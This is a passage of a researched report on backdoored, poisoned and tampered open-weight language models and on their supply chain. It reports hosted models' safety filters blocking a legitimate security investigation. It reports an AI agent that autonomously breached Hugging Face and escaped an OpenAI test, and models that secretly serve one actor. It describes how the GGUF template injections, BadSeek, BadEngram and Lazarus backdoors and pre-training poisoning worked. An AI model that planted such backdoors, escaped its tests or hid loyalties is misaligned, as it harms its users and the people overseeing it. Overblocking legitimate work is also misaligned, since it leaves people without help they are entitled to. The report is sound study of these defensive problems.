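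Criminals also used Hugging Face for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a campaign that infected computers through a JavaScript package and kept its malware on Hugging Face. By April 2026, its operator was also saving stolen data there in private datasets. The attack didn't involve an AI model, but a company that allows its machines to connect to Hugging Face might not have noticed the traffic.

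In November 2026 JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation. On 24 November a new account uploaded files presented as a small Llama model, which contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an access key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these that the uploader was ARTEX, a cyberattack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but could not identify the person directing it.

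Five hours later the same account published another fake model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The places where the agent would have collected stolen data were empty, so there is no known victim. Both models came with Python files that could run if a user had turned on a setting that allows it. The setting has legitimate uses, since some new model designs need their own code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model hubs, too many to check by hand.

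### Altered chat templates

Two days later, a researcher who publishes under the name Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five contained malicious GGUF files, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Two accounts had uploaded the files, and both had tampered with the chat template, the script that assembles the text a model reads.

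An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part that the software running the model never reads, so the model worked normally and the hidden program could not start by itself. On 26 November the account changed the templates so that the models would begin every reply with a line of commands. Running that line would extract and start the program. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could read saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

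The three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The timdedid template was a backdoor by the definitions given earlier, since it had a trigger and a hidden response that the attacker had chosen. It was crude, because the trigger phrase appears in many ordinary questions. The Mir2k template had no trigger, and users could see the attacker's command at the top of every reply. Attackers had started to subvert models in the wild, but they did so by editing a text script rather than the weights.

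The company Pillar Security had already described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues had measured their effect in 2026. Real attackers were using them within 16 months of Pillar's report, while the BadNets method had no comparable record of criminal use after nine years. One likely reason is that editing a template requires only a text editor, whereas planting a backdoor in weights requires training data, computing power and some skill.

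*Models Are Codes* had rated GGUF as secure in 2024 because nobody then knew of a way to make a GGUF file run code when opened. These five files didn't do that either, since nothing happened until a person or an agent ran a command. But the rating covered only the safety of loading a file, and a user might have taken it to cover the whole model.

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about 1 in 655,000. But most repositories contain no GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number that do at 226,310, which gives a more useful rate:

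5 / 226,310 = 0.0022 per cent, or about 1 in 45,000

This is the share of repositories that were malicious. The chance that any one download was malicious also depends on how popular the bad models were. MalHug's rate of 1 in 7,700 isn't directly comparable because it covered a different kind of attack, included proofs of concept and took in more than two years of uploads. Düzgün counted only the malicious files still online on one day, so the total excludes any that Hugging Face or their owners had already removed.

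The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks this down into 1,946 for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three from timdedid. Faisal reports a later total of 2,807. Düzgün calls the downloads victims in the title but acknowledges in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Many people may have downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November, when their copies would have contained the hidden program but not the template that would prompt them to start it.

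By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that day KIberblick found that one of the timdedid files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. The file's hash matched the one Düzgün had published.

The uploaders had advertised all five as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered the model so that it no longer refused requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026. These models are useful bait because strangers often make them, and people who want one expect it to differ from the developer's version. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people were waiting for.

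Düzgün's scan cannot detect a backdoor in the weights of any of the 3.27 million repositories. Without running the model, the tool reads the template and checks whether a file continues past the point where its weights should end. A backdoor learned in training changes the values of the weights but not the template or the file's length, so the scan would miss it. To look for such backdoors, Düzgün would have had to test the models' behaviour. The GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal, and a tester would still have to guess each trigger.

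### Has anyone found a backdoor in real weights?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights and using it against people who had not agreed to a test. The closest candidate is a 2025 incident that Banerjee and Aarne count as a real attack. Someone seeded public repositories with jailbreak text, which is written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek picked it up.

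In the DeepSeek case, an outsider published text that apparently influenced a leading company's model, without any access to the company. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had put the poison into their training sets themselves, and Graf and colleagues had only estimated how much would get through a developer's filters.

Whether it was a backdoor depends on how the text reached the model. If the model found the text by searching the web while answering, its weights had not changed, and the case belongs with attacks like the Cursor instruction in the Miasma worm. If the model had learned the text in training, a short reference to it might be enough to bring back the whole jailbreak, much as a trigger would. An investigator could tell which happened by turning web search off and by trying the same request on an older model trained before the text appeared.

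If the model did learn the jailbreak in training, that would be real-world data poisoning, but its effect was to remove a restriction for a user who wanted it removed. Ordinary users would be unlikely to type the necessary words, and nothing would happen to them if they didn't. This is very different from a coding model that secretly writes insecure code for one customer. People also share jailbreaks for fun, so a model could learn a popular one without anyone planning it. The case counts as an attack only because Banerjee and Aarne treat the planting as deliberate.

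An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been much worse, since anyone able to replace a popular model's weights could reach everyone who downloads it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains how an AI agent got in by two routes and moved through the company's systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the agent carried out the whole attack autonomously. The security company Elastic connects the intrusion with an escape from ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills. The only customer content Hugging Face said the intruder accessed was solutions to security challenges, in five datasets.

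Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. This is more convincing than most such statements, because a replaced file has a different hash and the hub keeps a history of changes. Hashes and change history don't help detect a backdoor that the uploader planted before publishing the model, because the file on the hub is then the one the uploader intended.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that weight backdoors don't exist, because few people can look for one. Ordinary malware leaves traces that outsiders can recognise, such as unfamiliar code in a package or a connection to a strange server. Even the altered templates were readable text. To find a backdoor in weights, an investigator needs the weights, the computers to run them and some idea of the trigger. If a company offers a model only through its own website, outsiders don't have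 the weights.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose N backdoored models are in use, and each has the same independent chance d that someone will discover the backdoor and report it publicly. The chance of no reports at all is then

P(no reports) = (1 − d)^N

If there were 20 such models and d were 20 per cent, the chance of no reports would be about 1 per cent, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that there were fewer than 20. If d were 1 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence. Even with nearly 300 backdoored models, that value of d would leave a 5 per cent chance of no reports. Nobody knows the true value, but MalHug and Düzgün's tool were not designed to find backdoors of this kind, which suggests that it is low. A company that found one might also replace the model without telling anyone.

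The lack of reported attacks using weight backdoors is still some evidence that criminals don't use them widely. The criminals in these cases got passwords, wallets and processing power with ordinary malware, which supports the argument Apruzzese and colleagues made about cheaper attacks. If criminals were using weight backdoors on a large scale, the frauds would probably have formed a pattern that some bank or insurer would have noticed. An intelligence service that used one backdoor once, against one target, would leave no such pattern.

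## How did backdoored weights become a concern of working security teams?

Security companies began researching backdoored weights before anyone had confirmed a criminal attack that used them. In 2020, a security analyst could still call attacks on models futuristic. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* both describe detectors for such models, and by November 2026 several smaller companies had built backdoored models to show how little it cost.

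### Entries in the security catalogues

Security teams organise much of their work around shared lists of attacks. One of the best known is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published a counterpart for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from companies such as IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They laid it out like ATT&CK so that analysts who had never trained a model could use it. They listed a pre-trained model with a backdoor among the ways an attacker might first get into a system.

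In 2021 MITRE turned the matrix into a larger catalogue called ATLAS. It has separate entries for poisoning training data, tampering with a model and compromising the AI supply chain. MITRE also collects case studies there and marks each as a real incident or an exercise by researchers.

OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws many companies use as checklists, published its first top ten for language-model applications in August 2023. Training data poisoning was third and supply-chain vulnerabilities were fifth. In the next edition, published in late 2024, the supply chain rose to third, and OWASP widened the poisoning entry to "data and model poisoning". In the new entry, OWASP warned that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears, and used the term "sleeper agent", which Hubinger and colleagues had made familiar in January 2024.

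NIST took a more academic approach, publishing the first full edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in January 2024 and revising it in March 2025. The taxonomy gives engineers, regulators and buyers common terms for these attacks, and it treats poisoned data and poisoned models as separate problems.

A security team that can cite a catalogue entry can cover backdoored models in a contract or test plan without first persuading anyone that academic papers matter. But an entry is poor evidence that an attack is common. OWASP's contributors ranked the risks by judgement, and the 2020 matrix appeared when hardly any company could name an attack on one of its models.

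### PoisonGPT and BadSeek

The French company Mithril Security released PoisonGPT in July 2023. Its researchers took GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, and used a published editing method to change one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name that differed by one letter from that of EleutherAI, GPT-J's real developer. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

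Liu, Ma and colleagues had already corrupted a trained model and considered how to get people to choose it. With PoisonGPT, Mithril corrupted a language model without ordinary retraining and uploaded it to a real model hub under a misspelt name, an old trick from attacks on software packages. Mithril was also developing a tool to prove a model's origin, so it had a commercial reason to show that users couldn't tell where a model came from.

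In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that quickly became popular. Some people wanted to ban it, while others thought it posed little risk to anyone who ran it on their own computers. In response, the engineer Shrivu Shankar built a backdoored model called BadSeek the following month to show that the weights themselves could be dangerous, and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*.

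BadSeek is an altered copy of a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, not from DeepSeek, as its name suggests. A language model passes text through a series of layers. Shankar changed only the first, so that it passed on the operator's instructions as if they contained an extra sentence requesting a backdoor. The remaining layers then produced the backdoor. When a user requested a web page, the model could add a link to a script on Shankar's website. In a second demonstration, it classified any email from his domain as safe, however suspicious.

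Shankar needed fewer than 100 example instructions and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Kurita and colleagues had trained their models on triggered text paired with the attacker's answer, but Shankar didn't need examples of malicious output because the model could already write the code once it had the instruction.

BadSeek was not very stealthy. It revealed the planted instruction when asked for its instructions, although Shankar thought an attacker could easily train it not to. One person who tried the public version received a clean page, while another received the malicious link and an explanation that the user had required it.

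One commenter also wrote that researchers had known about attacks on training for about ten years, and linked to a paper from 2010. Another thought that ordinary software packages were a far greater risk, because a programmer at least has to look at the code a model suggests before using it. That was a reasonable point about chatbots, but it is weaker for agents, which can run code nobody has read.

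Shankar thought it plausible that the American government would use the technique within a few years. He imagined the National Security Agency placing backdoored weights in a popular open-weight model, which a foreign adversary would then install on a network with no internet connection. He compared this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

### Paxton-Fear and AISLE

In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model so that an attacker could run commands on the user's machine. She used ten training examples, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The story first appeared in The Register, a technology news site, and soon spread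 to general technology sites in English and French.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples are not directly comparable with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Souly and colleagues put their documents among billions of words of pre-training text, as an outsider might, while Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished model, a method that lets the attacker choose every example. Ten is a low figure even for fine-tuning, since Boisvert and colleagues had needed about 100 poisoned traces to plant a reliable backdoor in an agent that way, but her experiment mainly made it easy to remember how few examples a backdoor can take.

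AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix security flaws, published a more thorough test the same month. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes how he backdoored five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The backdoor was triggered when the model was repairing code from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model then fixed the flaw correctly but added one harmless line that printed a message. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and computing cost about $30.

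He gave each model 941 repair tasks, and all five produced the same result.

| Code in the task | Tasks | Repairs with the extra line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files that had appeared in training | 150 | 100 |
| Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100 |
| Other C projects and operating systems | 162 | 0 |
| Other languages and real repairs | 166 | 0 |

The models also fixed the original flaw every time. The backdoor never activated in 328 tasks outside the kernel, so the true rate of false activations is probably below 0.9 per cent, if those tasks were typical of ordinary work. The evidence that the backdoor generalises to new kernel files is narrow, because all 463 of those tasks came from only four files.

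Schuster and colleagues had aimed a backdoor at particular code repositories in 2020, and it worked in about three-quarters of the targeted files. Mada separated targeted from untargeted code more cleanly, in much more capable models from three countries. Schuster's model suggested code with a real security weakness, while Mada's models added a harmless line. He expected reviewers to approve the patch once they saw that the bug was gone, but he did not test this, and many would probably ask what the extra line was for.

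Mada also wrote that this kind of attack had "already happened in the wild", citing PoisonGPT. That is wrong. Strangers could have downloaded PoisonGPT, but Mithril built it as a demonstration and announced it, and MITRE lists it in ATLAS as an exercise. The article ends by offering AISLE's own product, which customers can run on their own premises. AISLE therefore had an interest in making the danger sound already present, though this doesn't cast doubt on the measurements.

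### The demonstrations of October and November 2026

The next demonstration ran a backdoored model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which many developers already had. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery on 6 October, described a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that downloaded a program to steal passwords and keys from the developer's project when a trigger appeared. The model did this in all 50 tests with the trigger and behaved normally in all 50 without it. The whole demonstration cost less than $50. The model contained only a web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months after people had installed the model. The attacker in BadNets could not do this, because they had to choose the effect during training.

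This reached a wide audience of practitioners. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quoted it at length on a blog that many security professionals read. One reader asked whether a backdoored model was any worse than an ordinary program downloaded without checking its hash. Another replied that it was, because an analyst can trace a program's logic step by step but can't do the same with a set of weights. Steve Gibson and Leo Laporte spent much of an episode of the podcast *Security Now* on the subject. The episode summary, TWiT.tv's *Can You Trust Downloaded AI Models?* (2026), calls such backdoors "undetectable", which is too strong, because comparing an altered model with the original can expose the change.

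A week later Pillar Security (2026) announced BadEngram, an attack it had developed with the Japanese company Fujitsu. Several of the same researchers had shown how to hide a backdoor in a chat template. This time they looked at gated memory, a new component that lets a model store more knowledge without doing much more calculation. For each short run of words in the input, the model looks up learned values in a large table. It then adds a share of them to its working state:

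v = α W e

Here e is the set of values from the table, W is a matrix of weights that converts them into a usable form, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the values fit the current context. An attacker who changes W, the gate or the table can make the trigger feed unwanted content into the model while leaving the rest of the model as its developer released it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, first tested this on a tiny model that chose between five tools. The trigger set off the backdoor 96.6 per cent of the time, and the same inputs without it did so 0.1 per cent of the time. They then repaired one piece at a time to see which mattered. Restoring the clean table values or closing the gates cut the success rate to below half a per cent. With clean gates and corrupted content it stayed at 95.1 per cent, but with corrupted gates and clean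 content it was 8.9 per cent. The attack therefore needed an open gate, but most of its effect came from the stored and converted values.

They also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba had released in August. They altered 0.019 per cent of those weights to make the model answer dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The two columns come from separately trained versions of the backdoor.

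| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

A different trigger raised the HarmBench figure to 67.0 per cent. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one of the backdoored versions got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack works, but much less reliably than in the tiny model. It would mostly worry a company that offers the model to the public and depends on its refusals, because someone who just wants a model without refusals can remove them openly.

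Pillar's announcement goes somewhat further than the experiments. It names both Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as models that use gated memory, but Fogel and colleagues attacked only Qwen. Their DeepSeek test used an older model with 7 billion weights, to which they had added a memory component. That version gave harmful answers to 79.5 per cent of requests with the trigger and 23.9 per cent without it, so the backdoor would have been easy to notice. Pillar sells tools for securing AI systems, and Fujitsu planned to use the results in its own work on detecting tampering.

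Later in October, an academic paper tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later training, which the 250-document study had left open. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reports training models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then turning each one into a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor survived, and when 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text was poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92 per cent of the time. Some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005 per cent, and larger models were more vulnerable. These results make the attack look more feasible for an outsider who can only publish text on the web, although the poison would still have to get through a developer's filters.

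Microsoft published two demonstrations in the same week of November. In the first, called Lazarus, its researchers rewrote fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used, without any retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date alone made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Gu and colleagues had allowed for an attacker who wrote weights by hand, and Lazarus showed that this could work in a modern agent. Microsoft had not seen a real attacker use the technique.

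Two days later, on 12 November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can make coding agents run malicious code. Boisvert and colleagues had already studied both routes, but this warning came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, and from the researchers behind Defender, its main security product. In its 2020 interviews, Microsoft had found that most companies were unprepared for attacks on models. Now it was presenting such attacks to its security customers as a practical threat.

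By the end of the month, vendors were finding stranger triggers. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that behaved normally on an Nvidia chip but ran a command on an Apple computer, so a tester who used only the Nvidia chip would have missed the backdoor. CertiK had trained the model to react to slight differences in how the chips round the results of arithmetic.

### Secret loyalties

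AI safety researchers were more interested in who might control a very capable model than in stolen passwords. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that a small group, perhaps inside an AI company or a government, could seize power using AI systems secretly loyal to it. They wanted developers to audit models for such loyalties and to protect the training process well enough that insiders couldn't add them.

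*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the major machine learning conference ICML, developed this into a technical proposal. It defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. The definition covers more than backdoors because it doesn't require a trigger.

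If a company states publicly that its model will favour the company, customers, journalists and regulators can object, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. The paper therefore calls for technical ways to find secret loyalties. It also treats them as easier to investigate than emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that training produces by accident. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so an auditor can start by asking who that might be.

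This is an advantage, but probably a modest one. An auditor could list a few thousand plausible principals, far fewer than the number of possible triggers. But the auditor must also create the circumstances in which the model acts for its principal. Lamerton and Roger made those circumstances narrow, and their model passed audits that examined only its answers.

The paper's other piece of evidence is a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users caught the model searching for Musk's opinions. The searches appeared in its displayed reasoning, so the behaviour was badly hidden, whatever its cause. The case is better evidence that a model can defer to its owner than that anyone can conceal such deference.

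Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models could manage a sophisticated secret loyalty and were more concerned about backdoors in the near term. Their ranking of the routes implies that a developer should protect its training data first and then guard against swapped weights. Banerjee illustrates what he thinks is at stake with a separate fictional scenario, in which Chinese intelligence officers have spent years and billions of dollars finding flaws in one program after another. Once a few coding agents write most American software, the officers realise that corrupting a single model could affect the whole economy. They begin by stealing login details from engineers at a leading AI company.

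### What each group fears

The three groups use much of the same research but picture different attackers.

| Group | Likely attacker | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Anyone who supplies data, training or a finished model | The model gives the attacker's answer when a trigger appears |
| Security teams | A criminal or spy who republishes an altered model or adapter | An agent leaks passwords or runs malicious commands |
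| Safety researchers | A state, an insider or the head of an AI company | A widely used model quietly serves one actor |

These differences affect which defences seem worthwhile. A security team can compare a downloaded model with the developer's original, which works well if an outsider made the change. It doesn't help if an executive at the developer corrupted the original, which is the case safety researchers worry about. Customers of closed models can't make the comparison at all because they never receive the weights. One of Schneier's readers made this point when he asked why nobody seemed worried about triggers in closed models.

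Academics can treat a 48 per cent success rate as proof that an attack is possible. A criminal stealing passwords from many victims might find that rate good enough, but an intelligence service with one chance at one target might not.

### Why did it happen then?

The low cost of fine-tuning, a point stressed in several of the demonstrations, explains why one engineer could build BadSeek in a weekend. It does not explain very well why security teams became concerned when they did, since Liu, Ma and colleagues had corrupted most of their models within hours on a laptop in 2017, and few practitioners noticed.

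The spread of coding agents fits the timing of this concern better. A backdoored image classifier produces a wrong label, which the attacker must still find a way to profit from, but a backdoored agent can issue a command that runs with whatever permissions the user has granted. Agents also read outside files, web pages and messages, which give attackers more ways to deliver a trigger. Both changes weaken the old argument that criminals had easier options. Most of the demonstrations in the second half of 2026 involved an agent or a model that wrote code, and several ended with a command running on the user's machine. Agents can't be the whole explanation, however, because PoisonGPT appeared before they were common.

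Real incidents probably made security teams more receptive to concerns about backdoored weights. After years of malicious packages and pickle files, the teams knew that a model hub could deliver malware, so it was natural to ask about the weights too. The incident that most resembled the demonstrations came too late to have inspired them, because Düzgün reported the altered chat templates on 27 November 2026, two days after CertiK's article.

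Rivalry with China made the subject political. BadSeek's name played on DeepSeek's notoriety, and Pillar's announcement quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, on how attractive Chinese models had become to American companies as AI costs rose. In October 2026, Arghire reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 per cent more likely to write hackable code when told that the customer was a US defence contractor. An increase of that size would, for example, raise the number of hackable programs from 20 in every 100 to about 24. The finding resembles Banerjee and Aarne's example of a backdoored coding model, but a small statistical difference does not prove that anyone planted it. The model may have picked up an association from its training text.

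The focus on nationality can also mislead buyers. AISLE got the same results for Chinese, American and Canadian models, because people in any country can alter a model after its release.

Commercial interest explains much of the publicity. Mithril, AISLE, Pillar, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all had products to sell or in development, and a company gains little by publishing an attack that failed. The published success rates are therefore skewed toward attacks that worked. They can still be accurate, and outsiders can check some of the work because Shankar put BadSeek's weights online and Zhang released the code for the pre-training attack. The main finding also appears in papers by academics with no product to promote.

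The spread of coding agents is the most convincing of these explanations for 2026, because it changed what an attacker could gain. There is much less evidence about ordinary companies than about vendors. The large surveys of practitioners date from 2023 or earlier, and a 2026 survey by Kakkad and colleagues was very small. Security companies were offering protection against backdoored weights by the end of 2026, but nobody had measured how many of their customers were asking for it.

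## Why does running open-weight models on one's own machines make the problem more pressing?

Most recent demonstrations started from a model that anyone could download, change and republish. The danger grows as more people run such models themselves, especially if they let the models take actions on their computers. Downloads have risen rapidly, but they are a poor guide to how many people run models locally.

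### How common is local use?

Hugging Face published its latest review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November 2026. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the hub held more than 3 million public models, and people had built more than 170,000 models from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family.

Alibaba's own figures are higher. In August, the company claimed 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, which are models others have made by altering Qwen (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives at about that time, according to Constellation Research. *State of Open Models in 2026*, from theCUBE Research, puts Qwen's downloads at roughly 2 billion over seven months. Alibaba may have included other sites, such as the Chinese hub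 ModelScope.

None of these totals counts users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model file. One company's automated tests may download the same model every day, while another company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Much of the traffic is also unrelated to chatbots or agents. For example, a small model that helps software search text had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to theCUBE Research.

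Chinese models lead on all the usual measures. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models. In March 2025 the Chinese models had 97 million downloads in total and the American ones had 177 million. A year later the Chinese models had 1.15 billion and the American ones had 723 million. Hugging Face (2026) gave a lower Chinese share in its spring review, probably in part because it counted every kind of model.

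| Measure | Period | Chinese share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year before the spring 2026 review | 41 | Hugging Face |
| New derivatives of leading language models | February 2026 | 70 | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by the top open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models | January 2026 | 72.7 | Lambert and Brand |

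These figures don't separate local use from hosted use, because cloud companies download open weights too. GGUF files are a better sign of local use, since people mostly run them on personal machines. theCUBE Research reports that repositories declaring GGUF support grew by 464 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for repositories associated with two standard libraries. Better labelling probably explains some of that growth. Fogel and colleagues found about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, and Faisal's figure for November was 226,310, only about a quarter more. Local use is growing, but outsiders can't tell how fast because nobody collects usage figures from private machines.

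### Why organisations run their own models

A company that uses a hosted model sends its documents or code to another company. Some hospitals, law firms and defence contractors can't do that for legal reasons, and a network with no internet connection can't reach a hosted model.

Open models can also now do many jobs well enough at a lower price. In a software engineering test that 凤凰网科技 describes, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41. The performance gap was much wider in a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent. A company that runs a model itself must also pay for hardware, security reviews and specialist staff.

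A local copy keeps working when a provider withdraws its service. According to Silicon Sands News (2026), the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone for 18 days.

Hugging Face had another reason to run an open-weight model itself when it investigated the AI-driven intrusion of July 2026. Its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and first sent them to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the systems could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

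The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, traced which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no attack data or credentials left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the use of a Chinese model received even more attention than the intrusion.

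Hugging Face advised other organisations to vet a capable local model before they need one, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Vetting matters because a subverted model doing this work could have left the attacker's actions out of the timeline or passed on live credentials. Nobody has reported that GLM-5.2 did either, and the team used the version published by Z.ai itself. An organisation looking for an uncensored model during an attack might be less careful about its source.

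### What the user takes over

A company that hosts a model can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse and replace the model for every customer at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods are unreliable for open weights because anyone who runs the model can turn the filters off and no one can monitor all the copies.

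Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who misuse models, but the lack of central monitoring also makes subversion harder to notice. A provider with thousands of customers might see a model make the same strange request for several of them, while a person running a local copy would see only one odd event and have nothing to compare it with.

A bad open-weight model is also much harder to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads. OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not remove the copies people already had. One of the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 posed the same difficulty on a small scale, as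 it was still available from Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

More parties also handle open-weight models before users run them. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to add a backdoor and harder to establish who is responsible. In its spring review, Hugging Face found that models made by individuals and groups with no clear home country accounted for about half of all downloads. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune models, as the third-largest source of derivative models.

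Large companies build on other people's weights too. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, looks at the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026. Most were Chinese models that the publishers had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips.

### One download, from laboratory to laptop

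In an invented example, a laboratory called Alder releases a coding model, Alder-30B. A developer who wants to run it on a laptop searches for a smaller copy and chooses one that has many downloads and "Alder" in its name.

| Step | What happens | Who vouches for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder trains the model and publishes the weights | Alder |
| 2 | A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to write better Python | The hobbyist, known only by a username |
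| 3 | A second stranger merges that version with another Alder derivative | The second stranger, who tested only its coding |
| 4 | A volunteer compresses the merged model into a GGUF file and rewrites the chat template | The volunteer |
| 5 | A download service copies the file and lists its hash | The service, which confirms only that its copy is exact |
| 6 | The developer downloads the file, checks the hash and connects the model to a coding agent | Nobody except the developer |

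The hash matches, so the developer knows the file did not change between the service and the laptop. But the developer cannot tell from the match what the three strangers did. Comparing the file's hash with Alder's would not help, because fine-tuning, merging and compression all produce a different file even when everyone is honest.

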